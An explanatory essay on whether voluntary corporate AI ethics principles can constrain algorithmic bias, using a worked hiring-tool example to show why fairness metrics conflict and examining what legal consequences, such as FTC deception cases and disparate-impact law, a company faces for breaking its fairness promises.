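# Voluntary AI ethics principles and algorithmic bias: the case that they are too weak, and the replies

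## What do companies promise about algorithmic bias, and what is the complaint against those promises?

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how an automated system treats groups of people, or in how often it makes mistakes about them, that puts some groups at a disadvantage. A program that ranks job applicants is biased if it places women below equally good men, which can happen even if no one wrote a rule about sex. Since about 2016, many companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) have responded to public worry about such cases by publishing AI ethics principles, which are short statements of the values they say their AI will respect. No law requires companies to adopt these principles, which nearly always include fairness.

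Some researchers think these statements change little because companies face no consequences for breaking them. This is the toothlessness critique. To judge it, readers need to know how bias gets into a system, because that determines what a promise of fairness would have to cover.

### How a hiring tool becomes biased

Software that sorts job applications to find good employees usually relies on machine learning. Programmers give a system many past examples, and it finds patterns that go with the outcome they want. Somebody has to define that outcome. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a firm that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. In this example, poorer people seldom live in the city centre, so they travel further, and traffic jams and bad public transport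 delay them more often. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the software will mark them down, even where they outperform their colleagues in other ways and nobody at the firm intended to disadvantage them.

The past examples can carry bias too. In the 1980s a British medical school with far more applicants than places developed a program to help sort them, using its admission files from earlier years as the examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff who made the earlier decisions had done the same. Examples can also be misleading because of how people gathered them. Police who concentrate on one neighbourhood will record more crime there than elsewhere, even if the true level is average, and a system trained on those records will direct them back to the same neighbourhood.

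A recruiter could overrule a tool's ranking of applicants, but Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people often accept a decision a computer has prepared, because they lack the time, context or skill to check it, and because following the computer lets them avoid some of the responsibility. The organisation that uses a system to make decisions about people (the deployer) also often buys it from the company that built it (the vendor). Many of the important choices are fixed before the purchase, and their effects may appear only once real applicants go through the system. A vendor's promise of fairness therefore covers only part of the process. Rejected applicants usually cannot find out why the system ranked them where it did.

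The law already covers some of this under the term disparate impact, which describes a rule or tool that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a legally protected group without adequate justification. The lateness criterion may be an example, since it mentions no group. Whether it would be unlawful depends largely on how well the firm could justify it, which might be easy for a bus driver's job. But most discrimination statutes protect listed characteristics such as skin colour, and Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that an AI system can sort people into new classes that correlate with none of them and still treat people unfairly. In such cases, a voluntary promise could, at least on paper, go further than the law.

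### What the companies have promised

*Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (De Laat, 2021) dates the wave of principles from 2016. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft for developing benchmarks and best practices, began the same year. Members declare that they will "endeavor to uphold" its tenets. Google and SAP, the German business-software company, published their own principles in 2018.

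Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched for documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI and found 84, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had written 19 of them and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had issued one independently. Justice and fairness appeared in 68 of the documents, second only to transparency, which appeared in 73.

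The 68 documents in this category may have very little in common, because it covers bias, discrimination, equality, diversity, access to AI and the right to challenge a decision. Jobin and colleagues stress that they found agreement on the words but substantial divergence over what the words mean, why they matter and how to act on them. They also found that companies wrote of discrimination significantly less often than of fairness or unwanted bias. They give no reason. It may be habit, or companies may be avoiding the word because statutes use it.

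Companies that publish AI principles almost always promise fairness. De Laat looked only at firms with substantial in-house AI expertise, leaving out Chinese companies and those that publish mainly in languages other than English, and found 24 that had committed to principles. Nineteen of these had issued their own statements, and fairness, absence of bias or inclusion was the only heading that all 19 covered. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 corporate, government and academic guidelines and found fairness in 17. The later published version covered 22 guidelines and found fairness in 82% of them, according to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022).

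Google published seven AI principles in June 2018, including this one: "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias." The company said it would "seek to avoid unjust impacts on people", particularly those related to race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability, and political or religious belief. This list is wider than that of most discrimination statutes, which seldom cover income. But the obligation is much weaker, since a company can seek to avoid unjust impacts and still cause them. Google also conceded that distinguishing fair from unfair biases "is not always simple" and differs across cultures. Yet it introduced the principles as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products, which is a strong claim when the bias principle depends on a distinction that Google itself called difficult.

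Google revised its *AI Principles* on 4 February 2025, removing the list of characteristics from its fairness promise. The promise is now only the phrase "avoid unfair bias", in a bullet point about design, testing and monitoring.

Microsoft's *Principles and approach* still lists fairness first among six principles, stating that "AI systems should treat all people fairly." Microsoft's *Identify guiding principles for responsible AI* adds that systems should avoid affecting "similarly situated groups of people in different ways". This is closer to a checkable standard, but applying it requires deciding who counts as similarly situated. For example, if a job starts at eight, it is unclear whether an applicant who lives next door to the office and one who lives ninety minutes away are in the same situation.

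A third company, Workday, sells software that employers use to recruit and manage staff, so its promise bears directly on the hiring example. In *Workday's Continued Diligence to Ethical AI and ML Trust*, Trindel, who headed the company's machine-learning trust programme, dates its commitment to 2019. Trindel wrote that Workday designs its AI "to support equitable recommendations" and uses a risk-based review because bias can enter in many ways. The company's current page, *Responsible AI*, has a principle headed "Promote fairness and transparency". The sentence under that heading describes a review for "unintended consequences" and does not contain the word "bias".

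Companies still treat their AI principles as current. In *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Google vice presidents Richardson and King (2026) present the report as an account of how the company applies its AI principles to its products and research.

Corporate AI principles are soft law, meaning norms that state what should be done but that no court or regulator can directly enforce. Binding law, by contrast, means statutes, regulations and court-made rules whose breach can bring penalties or damages. Self-regulation means rules that a firm or industry writes and polices for itself, so corporate principles qualify only if the company does some policing. Soft law is the wider term, since governments and international bodies produce it too, and *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020) uses it for AI principles of every origin.

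### The complaint

Critics claim that the principles draw no clear boundary, that breaking them has no consequences, that they give no protection against competitive pressure, and that they serve as public relations. Few critics make all four claims with equal force, and each claim requires different evidence.

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gives the most careful statement of the complaint about boundaries. Mittelstadt calls fairness an "essentially contested concept", one that people can sincerely and rationally interpret in conflicting ways according to their political and philosophical beliefs. A statement that has to suit many industries and interests will become abstract, because only abstract wording will get everyone's agreement. Developers then settle the disagreement as they see fit when they have to build something. If Mittelstadt is right, even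 a more carefully drafted fairness clause would not decide the hard cases. How far numerical tests of fairness could settle those cases is disputed.

Hagendorff argues that ethics lacks mechanisms to enforce its own claims. A company may lose reputation, or an engineer may lose membership of a professional body, but these are weak threats. Mittelstadt makes the same point by contrasting AI with medicine, where a doctor can lose the licence to practise. Rességuier and Rodrigues (2020), whose paper *AI ethics should not remain toothless!* gave the critique its metaphor, hold that ethics has powerful teeth but that the AI field barely uses them. They say the field has instead confined ethics to lists of principles and used it as a substitute for law.

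Mittelstadt writes that "Ethics has a cost". The costs Mittelstadt names are consulting the people a system will affect, placing an ethicist in the development team, and settling conflicts between rival readings of a principle. A business that values speed and profit may drop this work when it interferes with either. Hagendorff likewise argues that an economic logic drives AI development and that skipping ethical considerations is the easiest course, and borrows the sociologist Ulrich Beck's image of ethics as a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aeroplane. Both describe pressure inside the firm, but neither shows the stronger claim that a company which spends money on fairness will lose business to one which doesn't.

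Critics charged early on that the principles were public relations. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, wrote that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'", an easy option for policymakers unable or unwilling to legislate. Hagendorff adds that companies' guidelines suggest to legislators that specific laws are unnecessary, and can calm public criticism while the criticised practice continues. This is usually called ethics washing, which means adopting the appearance of ethical conduct for reputation or to avoid regulation, without changing practice to match. Mittelstadt argues that a developer gives up nothing by signing a code without clear, enforceable obligations, and can gain trust immediately.

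*The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) makes the most sweeping version of the complaint, calling the principles "meaningless", "isolated" and "toothless". Munn calls them meaningless because their terms are so contested that a company can define them to fit product features and business goals it has already chosen. They are isolated because the industry and technical education largely ignore ethics, so a code attached to one product doesn't change the company's culture. They are toothless because they carry no penalties, fit comfortably with corporate incentives, and lend themselves to ethics washing. The charge of isolation is Munn's main addition to the four claims, and it concerns whether a written code changes what engineers do. Munn also argues that principles do active harm by drawing money and people away from more productive work such as auditing (structured checks of a system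 against stated criteria). This argument assumes that the money would otherwise go to audits.

These writers also cite one another. Munn cites Hagendorff, Mittelstadt, and Rességuier and Rodrigues, and Mittelstadt cites Hagendorff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be. Much of the case is argued from how companies and professions work, with a few studies of behaviour in support. The case also has some internal tension. If companies publish principles for the sake of their reputations, then they care about reputation, and publicly failing to keep the principles should hurt them. Mittelstadt partly accepts this but replies that reputational risk lasts only as long as the public is paying attention. A job applicant who never learns why they were rejected is unlikely to attract much public attention.

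Defenders of principles accept much of this criticism but draw a different conclusion. They see principles as a first stage: a company states its values, then turns them into specific requirements, and then someone, perhaps the state, enforces them. On this view, a fairness clause that decides no hard case has not failed, because the specific requirements come later. De Laat offers some evidence for this position. He found that about three of the largest companies had taken valuable steps towards implementation, chiefly by building software tools and releasing them openly, and he concluded that the charge of mere ethics washing does not apply to them. Some ten companies had also publicly called for government regulation alongside self-regulation, mostly for high-risk uses. That fits poorly with the theory that principles exist to prevent regulation, though Hagendorff had already dismissed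 one such call, from Google, as vague and superficial. Several critics are closer to the defenders' view than their papers' titles suggest. Wagner lists six conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when the commitment conflicts with the law. Mittelstadt ends by saying that the real work of translating principles into practice is only beginning. He wrote that in 2019, so there should be specifications and enforcement by now.

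## Can anyone tell when a fairness principle has been broken?

Checking whether a company has kept a promise to avoid unfair bias requires measurement. Researchers have proposed many fairness metrics, which are numerical tests that compare a system's decisions or errors across groups. These metrics often conflict, so a hiring tool can pass one and fail another on the same applicants. In most realistic cases, the conflict follows from arithmetic, and better engineering cannot remove it.

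### One hiring tool, several verdicts

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to an employer that screens them with an automated tool. In group A, 500 applicants are qualified, meaning they would do the job well, compared with 200 in group B. The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the property a tool tries to predict, so here it is 50% for group A and 20% for group B. The arithmetic is the same whether the gap comes from unequal schooling, from who heard about the vacancy, or from a slanted definition of "qualified", such as the lateness criterion described earlier.

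The tool is fairly good at its job but makes mistakes in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants the tool picks | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants the tool picks | 100 | 40 |
| Share of all applicants picked | 50% | 20% |
| Share of qualified applicants picked | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants picked | 20% | 5% |
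| Share of picks who are qualified | 80% | 80% |

The simplest metric is whether the tool picks the same share of each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this statistical parity and considers it well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. The tool fails this test because it picks half of group A and a fifth of group B.

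Another metric, Chouldechova's error rate balance, requires the false negative rate and the false positive rate to each be equal across groups. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people the tool misses, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it picks. The tool misses 20% of the qualified applicants in each group, so it meets the requirement for false negatives. It fails the requirement for false positives, because an unqualified applicant from A is four times as likely to be picked as one from B.

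The last metric, predictive parity, reflects the employer's concern that a pick from one group be as reliable as a pick from the other. The tool passes because 80% of its picks from each group are qualified.

If we count the two error rates separately, the tool passes two tests and fails two. Its vendor could truthfully say that qualified people have the same chance of being picked whichever group they belong to, and could call this "no unfair bias". A rejected applicant from group B could truthfully reply, using the same table, that the tool picks people from A two and a half times as often as people from B, and is far more likely to pick unqualified people if they are from A.

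### The four-fifths rule

US regulators have a rule of thumb for comparing selection rates. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, sets it out in its guidelines on employee selection. The agency generally regards a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, which can start a disparate-impact case (EEOC, 2024). In the example, the ratio is 20% divided by 50%, or 0.4, which is half the four-fifths threshold.

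The rule allows exceptions. A gap smaller than one-fifth can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants. The agencies also look first at the whole selection process. If the final result shows no adverse impact, they will usually leave the separate stages alone, so a screening tool that favours one group could escape attention if later interviews evened out the numbers.

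An employer that fails the four-fifths rule can still defend its procedure by validating it, for instance with data showing that it predicts important parts of job performance. The employer in the example would point out that 80% of the people it picked are qualified. Failing the rule therefore raises the question of whether the procedure is justified, which the employer answers with a different metric.

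### Why no tool can pass every test

Chouldechova shows that the conflict follows from how the metrics are defined. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people are qualified. If the tool's false negative rate is FNR, it misses that share of the qualified people and correctly picks the other (1 − FNR) × pN.

Now let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of all picks who are qualified. For every correct pick there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 80%, that is one wrong pick for every four correct ones. The number of wrong picks is therefore (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. The false positive rate, FPR, is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people who are unqualified. N cancels, which leaves:

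FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B, p/(1 − p) is 0.2/0.8, so the result is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are identical, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates. The exceptions are a tool that never picks an unqualified person and one that never picks a qualified person.

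The example is hard to repair. To lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, the tool could pick only 25 unqualified people from A. If 80% of its picks must still be qualified, it could then pick only 100 qualified people from A and would turn away the other 400. Raising group B's rate to 20% is impossible under the same requirement, because the tool would pick 160 unqualified people from B and need 640 qualified ones, but B has only 200. To satisfy the four-fifths rule while keeping the 500 picks from A, the employer would have to pick at least 400 people from B, and at least half of those would be unqualified.

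Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for tools that give each person a probability. They set three conditions. The first, calibration within groups, requires that of the people given a 30% chance in each group, about 30% turn out to have the property being predicted. The other two require the average score to be the same in both groups among people who have the property, and also among people who lack it. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A tool that approximately meets all three must be close to one of those two cases. The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of human recruiters.

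Both papers grew out of a public argument over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which makes the tool, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a tool that passed Northpointe's test had to fail ProPublica's. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the threshold for "high risk" too low, but the imbalance persisted at the higher threshold they preferred.

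Unequal error rates can harm people even when there is a mathematical reason for them. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which high-risk defendants get a long sentence and everyone else a short one. For two defendants from different groups who would not reoffend, the expected difference in sentence is the gap between the two sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk rating adds ten months and the rates differ by 20 percentage points, people in the worse-treated group who would not reoffend serve an extra two months on average. In hiring, a false positive helps the applicant, and the harmful error is the false negative. Which error rate matters therefore depends on what the tool is for, but a company-wide promise of fairness has to cover every use.

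The impossibility results also do not justify every disparity between groups. Suppose the tool picked only 80 of group B's 200 qualified applicants, along with 20 unqualified ones. It would now miss 60% of the qualified people in B, compared with 20% in A. A gap this large is avoidable, since the original tool did better on the same applicants. But 80% of the tool's picks from B would still be qualified, and a vendor that reported only that figure could present the defect as equal treatment.

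### Agreeing on the word

No calculation can settle which of these tests a company promised to pass. Chouldechova says that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Mittelstadt describes it as an essentially contested concept, and the metrics illustrate this because each suits a different reasonable view. Someone who thinks jobs should be shared evenly between groups will look at selection rates, while someone who thinks equally able people deserve equal chances will look at the false negative rate. An employer may care most about predictive value, and Kleinberg and colleagues give a good reason to take that seriously: if the same score means different things in different groups, whoever uses the scores has an incentive to treat the groups differently.

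All three people could sign a statement promising fair AI. Mittelstadt argues that their agreement doesn't support any particular test, because consensus on a principle doesn't extend to the norms and technical requirements later derived from it. Each of those steps needs its own justification, and there is no accepted ranking of principles for when they conflict. Medicine has the same problem, but it also has ethics committees, licensing bodies and a long record of earlier cases to help settle it. Mittelstadt allows that loose wording can help, since it leaves room to fit a requirement to its setting. At worst, it hides a disagreement of principle that appears only when somebody builds the system.

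Parts of the US government currently disagree about this. The EEOC's guidelines treat a large gap in selection rates as a sign of discrimination and require the employer to justify the gap. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that those guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of what the employer probably intended, and so push employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this broke the law against discrimination.

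A vendor that adjusted the hiring tool to bring its selection rates closer together could be causing discrimination in the Justice Department's view, but an employer that didn't justify the 0.4 ratio would be discriminating under the guidelines. A company that has promised only to "avoid unfair bias" could cite that promise to defend either course.

The four-fifths rule may not survive this dispute. The guidelines were still in force when the opinion appeared, but the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), published in July, reported that the commission planned to rescind them, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The federal personnel office has already removed references to the guidelines from its own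 hiring rules, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The statute still provides for disparate-impact claims, so if the guidelines are rescinded, private employers would still face liability but would lose the standard method of defending a selection test.

Some breaches are still clear, even though fairness is a contested concept. Few people would defend the British medical school's admissions program under any reading of fairness. It is harder to judge tools like the one in the example, which do well by some reasonable standards and badly by others.

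### Choosing a convenient test

When several standards are available, a company can pick the one that makes its product look best. Munn mentions the philosopher Luciano Floridi's worry about "ethics shopping", in which developers borrow from different ethical frameworks to assemble norms that are easy to meet. Munn thinks the terms are so loose that developers may not even need to do this.

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) shows how an engineer could test a model with many fairness metrics and report only the results that suit the company. The practice is named after p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant. Meding and Hagendorff trained a standard model on data from a US survey of medical spending to predict how much care people would use, then checked it for racial bias with 12 metrics. Four indicated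 bias against white people and eight indicated bias against black people.

Meding and Hagendorff also found that a company could keep a single metric and change the result by changing the list of groups it tests. On one measure of error, the model showed a racial gap of 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. Statisticians would normally call this gap significant because the interval excludes zero. But the data held 134 characteristics, and testing that many will produce some gaps by chance, so good practice is to widen the intervals. Once they did this, the interval for race included zero and the gap was no longer significant. The correction is sound, but it means that a company wanting a clean result could test dozens of irrelevant characteristics alongside race and then accurately report that it had found no significant racial gap on that measure.

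Critics determined to accuse a company of bias could also search until they found a group that its algorithm appeared to treat badly. Meding and Hagendorff found such groups in a simulation with 100 people, 1,000 randomly assigned characteristics and no built-in bias.

A company can change its fairness score even while keeping the same metric and model. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) used US census data to predict which people on low incomes had public health insurance. They measured racial fairness by the gap between groups in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever was larger. They then varied only how they ran the test: whether they compared the majority with all minorities together or with each group separately, whether they kept or dropped small groups, and whether they tested on everyone or on one of six narrower samples, such as Los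 Angeles residents or US citizens. These choices gave 28 ways to score the same model, and the scores differed vastly.

In the hiring example, the choice of groups can hide a problem. Suppose group B consists of two smaller communities, each with 100 qualified applicants, and the tool picks 95 from the first and 65 from the second. That is 160 out of 200, the same 80% as in group A. A check that treats B as one group finds nothing wrong, although qualified people in the second community are seven times as likely to be rejected as those in the first.

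These studies show what a company could do, but neither found a company doing it. Meding and Hagendorff say they cannot accuse Northpointe or ProPublica of choosing a metric in bad faith. They also point out that many algorithms are proprietary, which makes this kind of manipulation hard for outsiders to detect. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the practice is rare.

### Would it help to make companies choose?

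Defenders of ethical guidelines can accept all of this and still reject the critics' conclusion. Since the metrics conflict, and the right one for a court may be wrong for a recruiter, a general principle that named a single metric would be wrong for some uses. On this view, the principle should state the value in broad terms, and more detailed guidelines under it should require the company to choose a metric for each use, justify the choice and publish it. The guidelines' conditions must be clear enough for a person without special training to tell whether the company has met them, but they needn't specify how to build the system.

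This is a good answer to the charge that vague principles are meaningless. Suppose the vendor in the example had promised that its tool would pick qualified applicants from every racial group at rates within five percentage points of each other, measured each year on its customers' own applicants. Anyone with the data could then check whether it had kept its promise. People who care more about selection rates among all applicants could still object to that specific standard. The underlying disagreement that Mittelstadt describes would remain, but it would be explicit.

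A company can choose a metric, justify it and publish the result, yet still mislead its readers if it first calculated 12 metrics and picked the one with the best result. Meding and Hagendorff therefore recommend that developers settle on the groups and the metric before they see any results, and ideally register the plan with someone else, as some scientific journals now ask of researchers. They are less sure about publishing every metric. They say contradictory results could confuse people, although a full list would help to reveal the moral assumptions behind the choice. Simson and colleagues suggest running every plausible version of the check and examining the whole spread of scores. Publishing that spread would make it much harder for a vendor to pass off a single flattering figure as typical.

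The large vendors' public principles require none of this. Google's and Workday's include no metric or threshold, and Google's became harder to check in 2025, when the company stopped saying which groups it would compare. Microsoft's come closest, but the hiring tool passes their "similarly situated" test if the phrase means equally qualified applicants and fails if it means everyone who applied for the same job. The voluntary commitments AI companies made at the White House in 2023 were also vague.

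Technical documentation is more specific. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both published results from the Bias Benchmark for QA in the documents accompanying some of their language models. The benchmark contains questions about people from different social groups. Some can't be answered from the text provided, and the test records whether the model responds that it can't tell or gives a stereotyped answer. The companies named a measure and published a score, which is part of what the defenders ask for. But without a stated limit, a score can't show that anyone has broken a promise. It also reveals little about hiring, because a model that answers every question correctly could still rank one group's CVs below another's when an employer uses it.

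Even a vendor that wanted to do everything the defenders recommend could not directly calculate how many qualified applicants its tool missed. An employer can count how many people the tool picked from each group, and can later see how well the people it hired perform, but it will rarely find out how the people it rejected would have done. The strongest claim the vendor in the example could make, that the tool finds 80% of the qualified people in both groups, is therefore one of the hardest to verify. Rejected applicants don't even know the selection rates unless the law requires a bias audit or the company chooses to publish its figures.

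## What happens to a company that breaks its own principles?

Suppose the hiring tool in the earlier example rejects an applicant from group B, who somehow obtains the vendor's figures and concludes that the vendor has broken its promise to avoid unfair bias. The applicant can complain to the company or tell a journalist. To go further, the applicant needs a law to rely on, but the laws on false corporate promises mostly protect customers and shareholders, and a job applicant is usually neither.

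### What a rejected applicant can do

The applicant has no clear place to complain. In its 2018 principles, Google promised "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal" but named no one who would hear an appeal, and the outside ethics council it announced in 2019 lasted little more than a week. Suing the vendor for breach of contract would probably fail, because the applicant has no contract with the vendor and has paid it nothing. "Avoid unfair bias" is also probably too vague for a judge to enforce as a contract term.

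Finding the right regulator can be difficult too. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but that no single body coordinates them, which leaves some people without redress. It also reported that people often don't know an AI system is affecting them.

Even an applicant who finds the right regulator or court needs evidence. Katyal (2026), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2019, argues that companies' ownership of their algorithms is a central obstacle to accountability because outsiders cannot easily examine the algorithms. One of Katyal's examples is a 2018 complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union that Facebook let employers show advertisements for jobs such as roofing and driving only to men. The lawyers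 had trouble finding people to bring the case because a woman who never sees an advertisement doesn't know she missed it.

Discrimination law does give the applicant a claim, but publishing a fairness principle doesn't change the vendor's liability under that law. Duha Ali makes a similar distinction in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm* (2026). Ali describes international AI principles as unenforceable against a private company on their own terms, then looks for existing law that covers the same issues and matches the fairness principle to disparate-impact law.

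A principle might still affect a discrimination case indirectly. A vendor that tests its tool to keep its promise creates records that could help an applicant in court. Ali's abstract mentions a 2026 ruling, in connection with the discrimination suit against Workday, that narrowed discovery of the vendor's own bias tests. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Keeping such tests confidential may make vendors more willing to run them, but it also deprives applicants of what may be the best evidence.

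The table sets out the main possibilities under US law.

| Complaint | Who can bring it | What they must show | What the applicant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor broke its AI principle | Anyone, but only as a public complaint | Whatever persuades the company or the public | Perhaps an apology or a change of practice |
| The tool discriminated | The applicant or a public agency | Unlawful treatment of a protected group, or an unjustified effect on it | Possibly back pay, a job or a court order |
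| The vendor deceived its customers | A regulator, and under some state laws the customers | A misleading claim that mattered to buyers | Usually nothing directly |
| The vendor misled its investors | Shareholders or the financial regulator | A false statement that mattered to investors, usually made knowingly or recklessly | Nothing directly |
| The vendor broke its contract | The employer that bought the tool | A breach of a specific term | Nothing, unless the contract gives applicants rights |

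### Why a doctor has more to lose

Mittelstadt uses medicine to explain what AI development lacks. A patient harmed by a doctor has more options than someone harmed by an AI system. The comparison is apt because AI principles closely resemble the established principles of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt argues that four differences between the fields make principles much less likely to work in AI.

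Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health. They disagree about what health means, but their interests broadly align with the patient's. The law reinforces this with fiduciary duties, which require a person to put someone else's interests first. Companies that develop AI owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders, and no one in the process is entitled to come first as a patient is. Mittelstadt considers the objection that hospitals also have budgets to balance and that private firms develop many treatments. He replies that strict regulation stops medical institutions from sacrificing patients' welfare to financial pressures, while the rules on AI are patchier.

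In hiring, the gap is probably wider than this comparison suggests. The vendor's client is the employer, so even if vendors had a doctor's duty to their clients, they would not owe it to applicants. A closer medical parallel is the doctor who examines job applicants for an employer. US courts have traditionally held that such a doctor owes the applicant much less than a treating doctor owes a patient.

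Medicine has also built up detailed norms of good conduct over its long history as a profession. The American Medical Association adopted its first code in 1847, which dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Later editions gave more weight to patients' right to decide for themselves. The two largest computing associations, the IEEE and the ACM, have codes as well, but Mittelstadt finds them short, theoretical and lacking in specific advice. Developers come from many disciplines, and they may never learn whom their decisions hurt. When something goes wrong, it is rarely possible to trace it to one person.

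The third difference is that medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice. Hospital staff follow institutional policies and earlier cases, which committees and professional bodies have tested and revised over time. They seldom reason from high-level principles. Researchers have proposed methods for designing software around ethical values, but have tried them mainly in universities. Those methods bring affected people and ethical questions into the design process, but they cannot guarantee that the product reflects a particular value.

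In medicine, patients can sue for malpractice, and medical boards can end a doctor's career. The IEEE and the ACM can expel a member, but in most countries a software engineer needs no licence, so an expelled member can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which having a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforced the code and made it part of its culture.

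The history of medicine complicates this comparison. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began the Tuskegee study, in which doctors observed several hundred black men with syphilis and left the disease untreated, even after penicillin became the standard treatment. The Nuremberg Code set out principles for research on human beings in 1947, following the trials of Nazi doctors, but the study continued for another 25 years. The medical profession already had a shared aim, a long history and a code of ethics. Doctors could also lose their licences, but that penalty was not enough when nobody used it. After the press exposed the study, Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and federally funded research on human beings then needed approval from a review board.

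This history supports Mittelstadt's view that principles need enforcement. It gives less support to the idea that AI differs from medicine in kind, since medicine once lacked many of these mechanisms and had to build them. It also helps the defenders of principles, because the Nuremberg Code's insistence on consent survived into later research rules, although that took decades and a scandal. Mittelstadt suggested starting with licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. But he thought strong accountability unlikely in the near term, because AI is not a single profession and earlier proposals to license computing professionals had made little progress.

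### When a fairness claim becomes deception

A company can sometimes face legal consequences for a misleading voluntary promise. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. It treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company meant no harm. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product before making it, so a company that advertises its product as unbiased needs evidence first.

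The FTC applied this rule to IntelliVision, a seller of facial-recognition software, in December 2024. IntelliVision had advertised its software as free of gender and racial bias, and the FTC alleged that it lacked the evidence to support this claim. According to the complaint, the company also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, when it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. IntelliVision settled, and the order forbids it to misrepresent how well the software works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, and requires it to back any such claim with reliable testing.

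The commissioners had to confront the conflict between fairness metrics. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman the following month, wrote separately that he did not take the case to mean that unequal error rates are always bias. In his view, IntelliVision could have specified what it meant by bias, and because it had not, it needed evidence for every meaning that a reasonable customer might have understood. Critics of AI principles worry that vague wording lets a company choose a convenient test after the fact. Under Ferguson's reasoning, vague wording means the company needs more evidence, at least when it makes an unqualified claim about a product.

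IntelliVision paid no fine. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this sort, though it can seek more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks an order. The order against IntelliVision also provided nothing for anyone its software had misidentified. Individuals cannot sue under the federal statute, and state laws that let them sue often require them to have suffered a loss.

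In 2002, California's supreme court allowed Marc Kasky, a campaigner, to sue Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The two sides settled. In 2004, California voters changed the law so that private individuals can bring such a case only if the conduct caused them to lose money or property. A rejected job applicant who had never read the vendor's principles would struggle to show that those principles caused any loss.

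The FTC continued to police claims about AI in 2025. In April it announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said testing had found it only 53% accurate on general writing. The case concerned accuracy, while the government was becoming less willing to police bias. In July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its earlier orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

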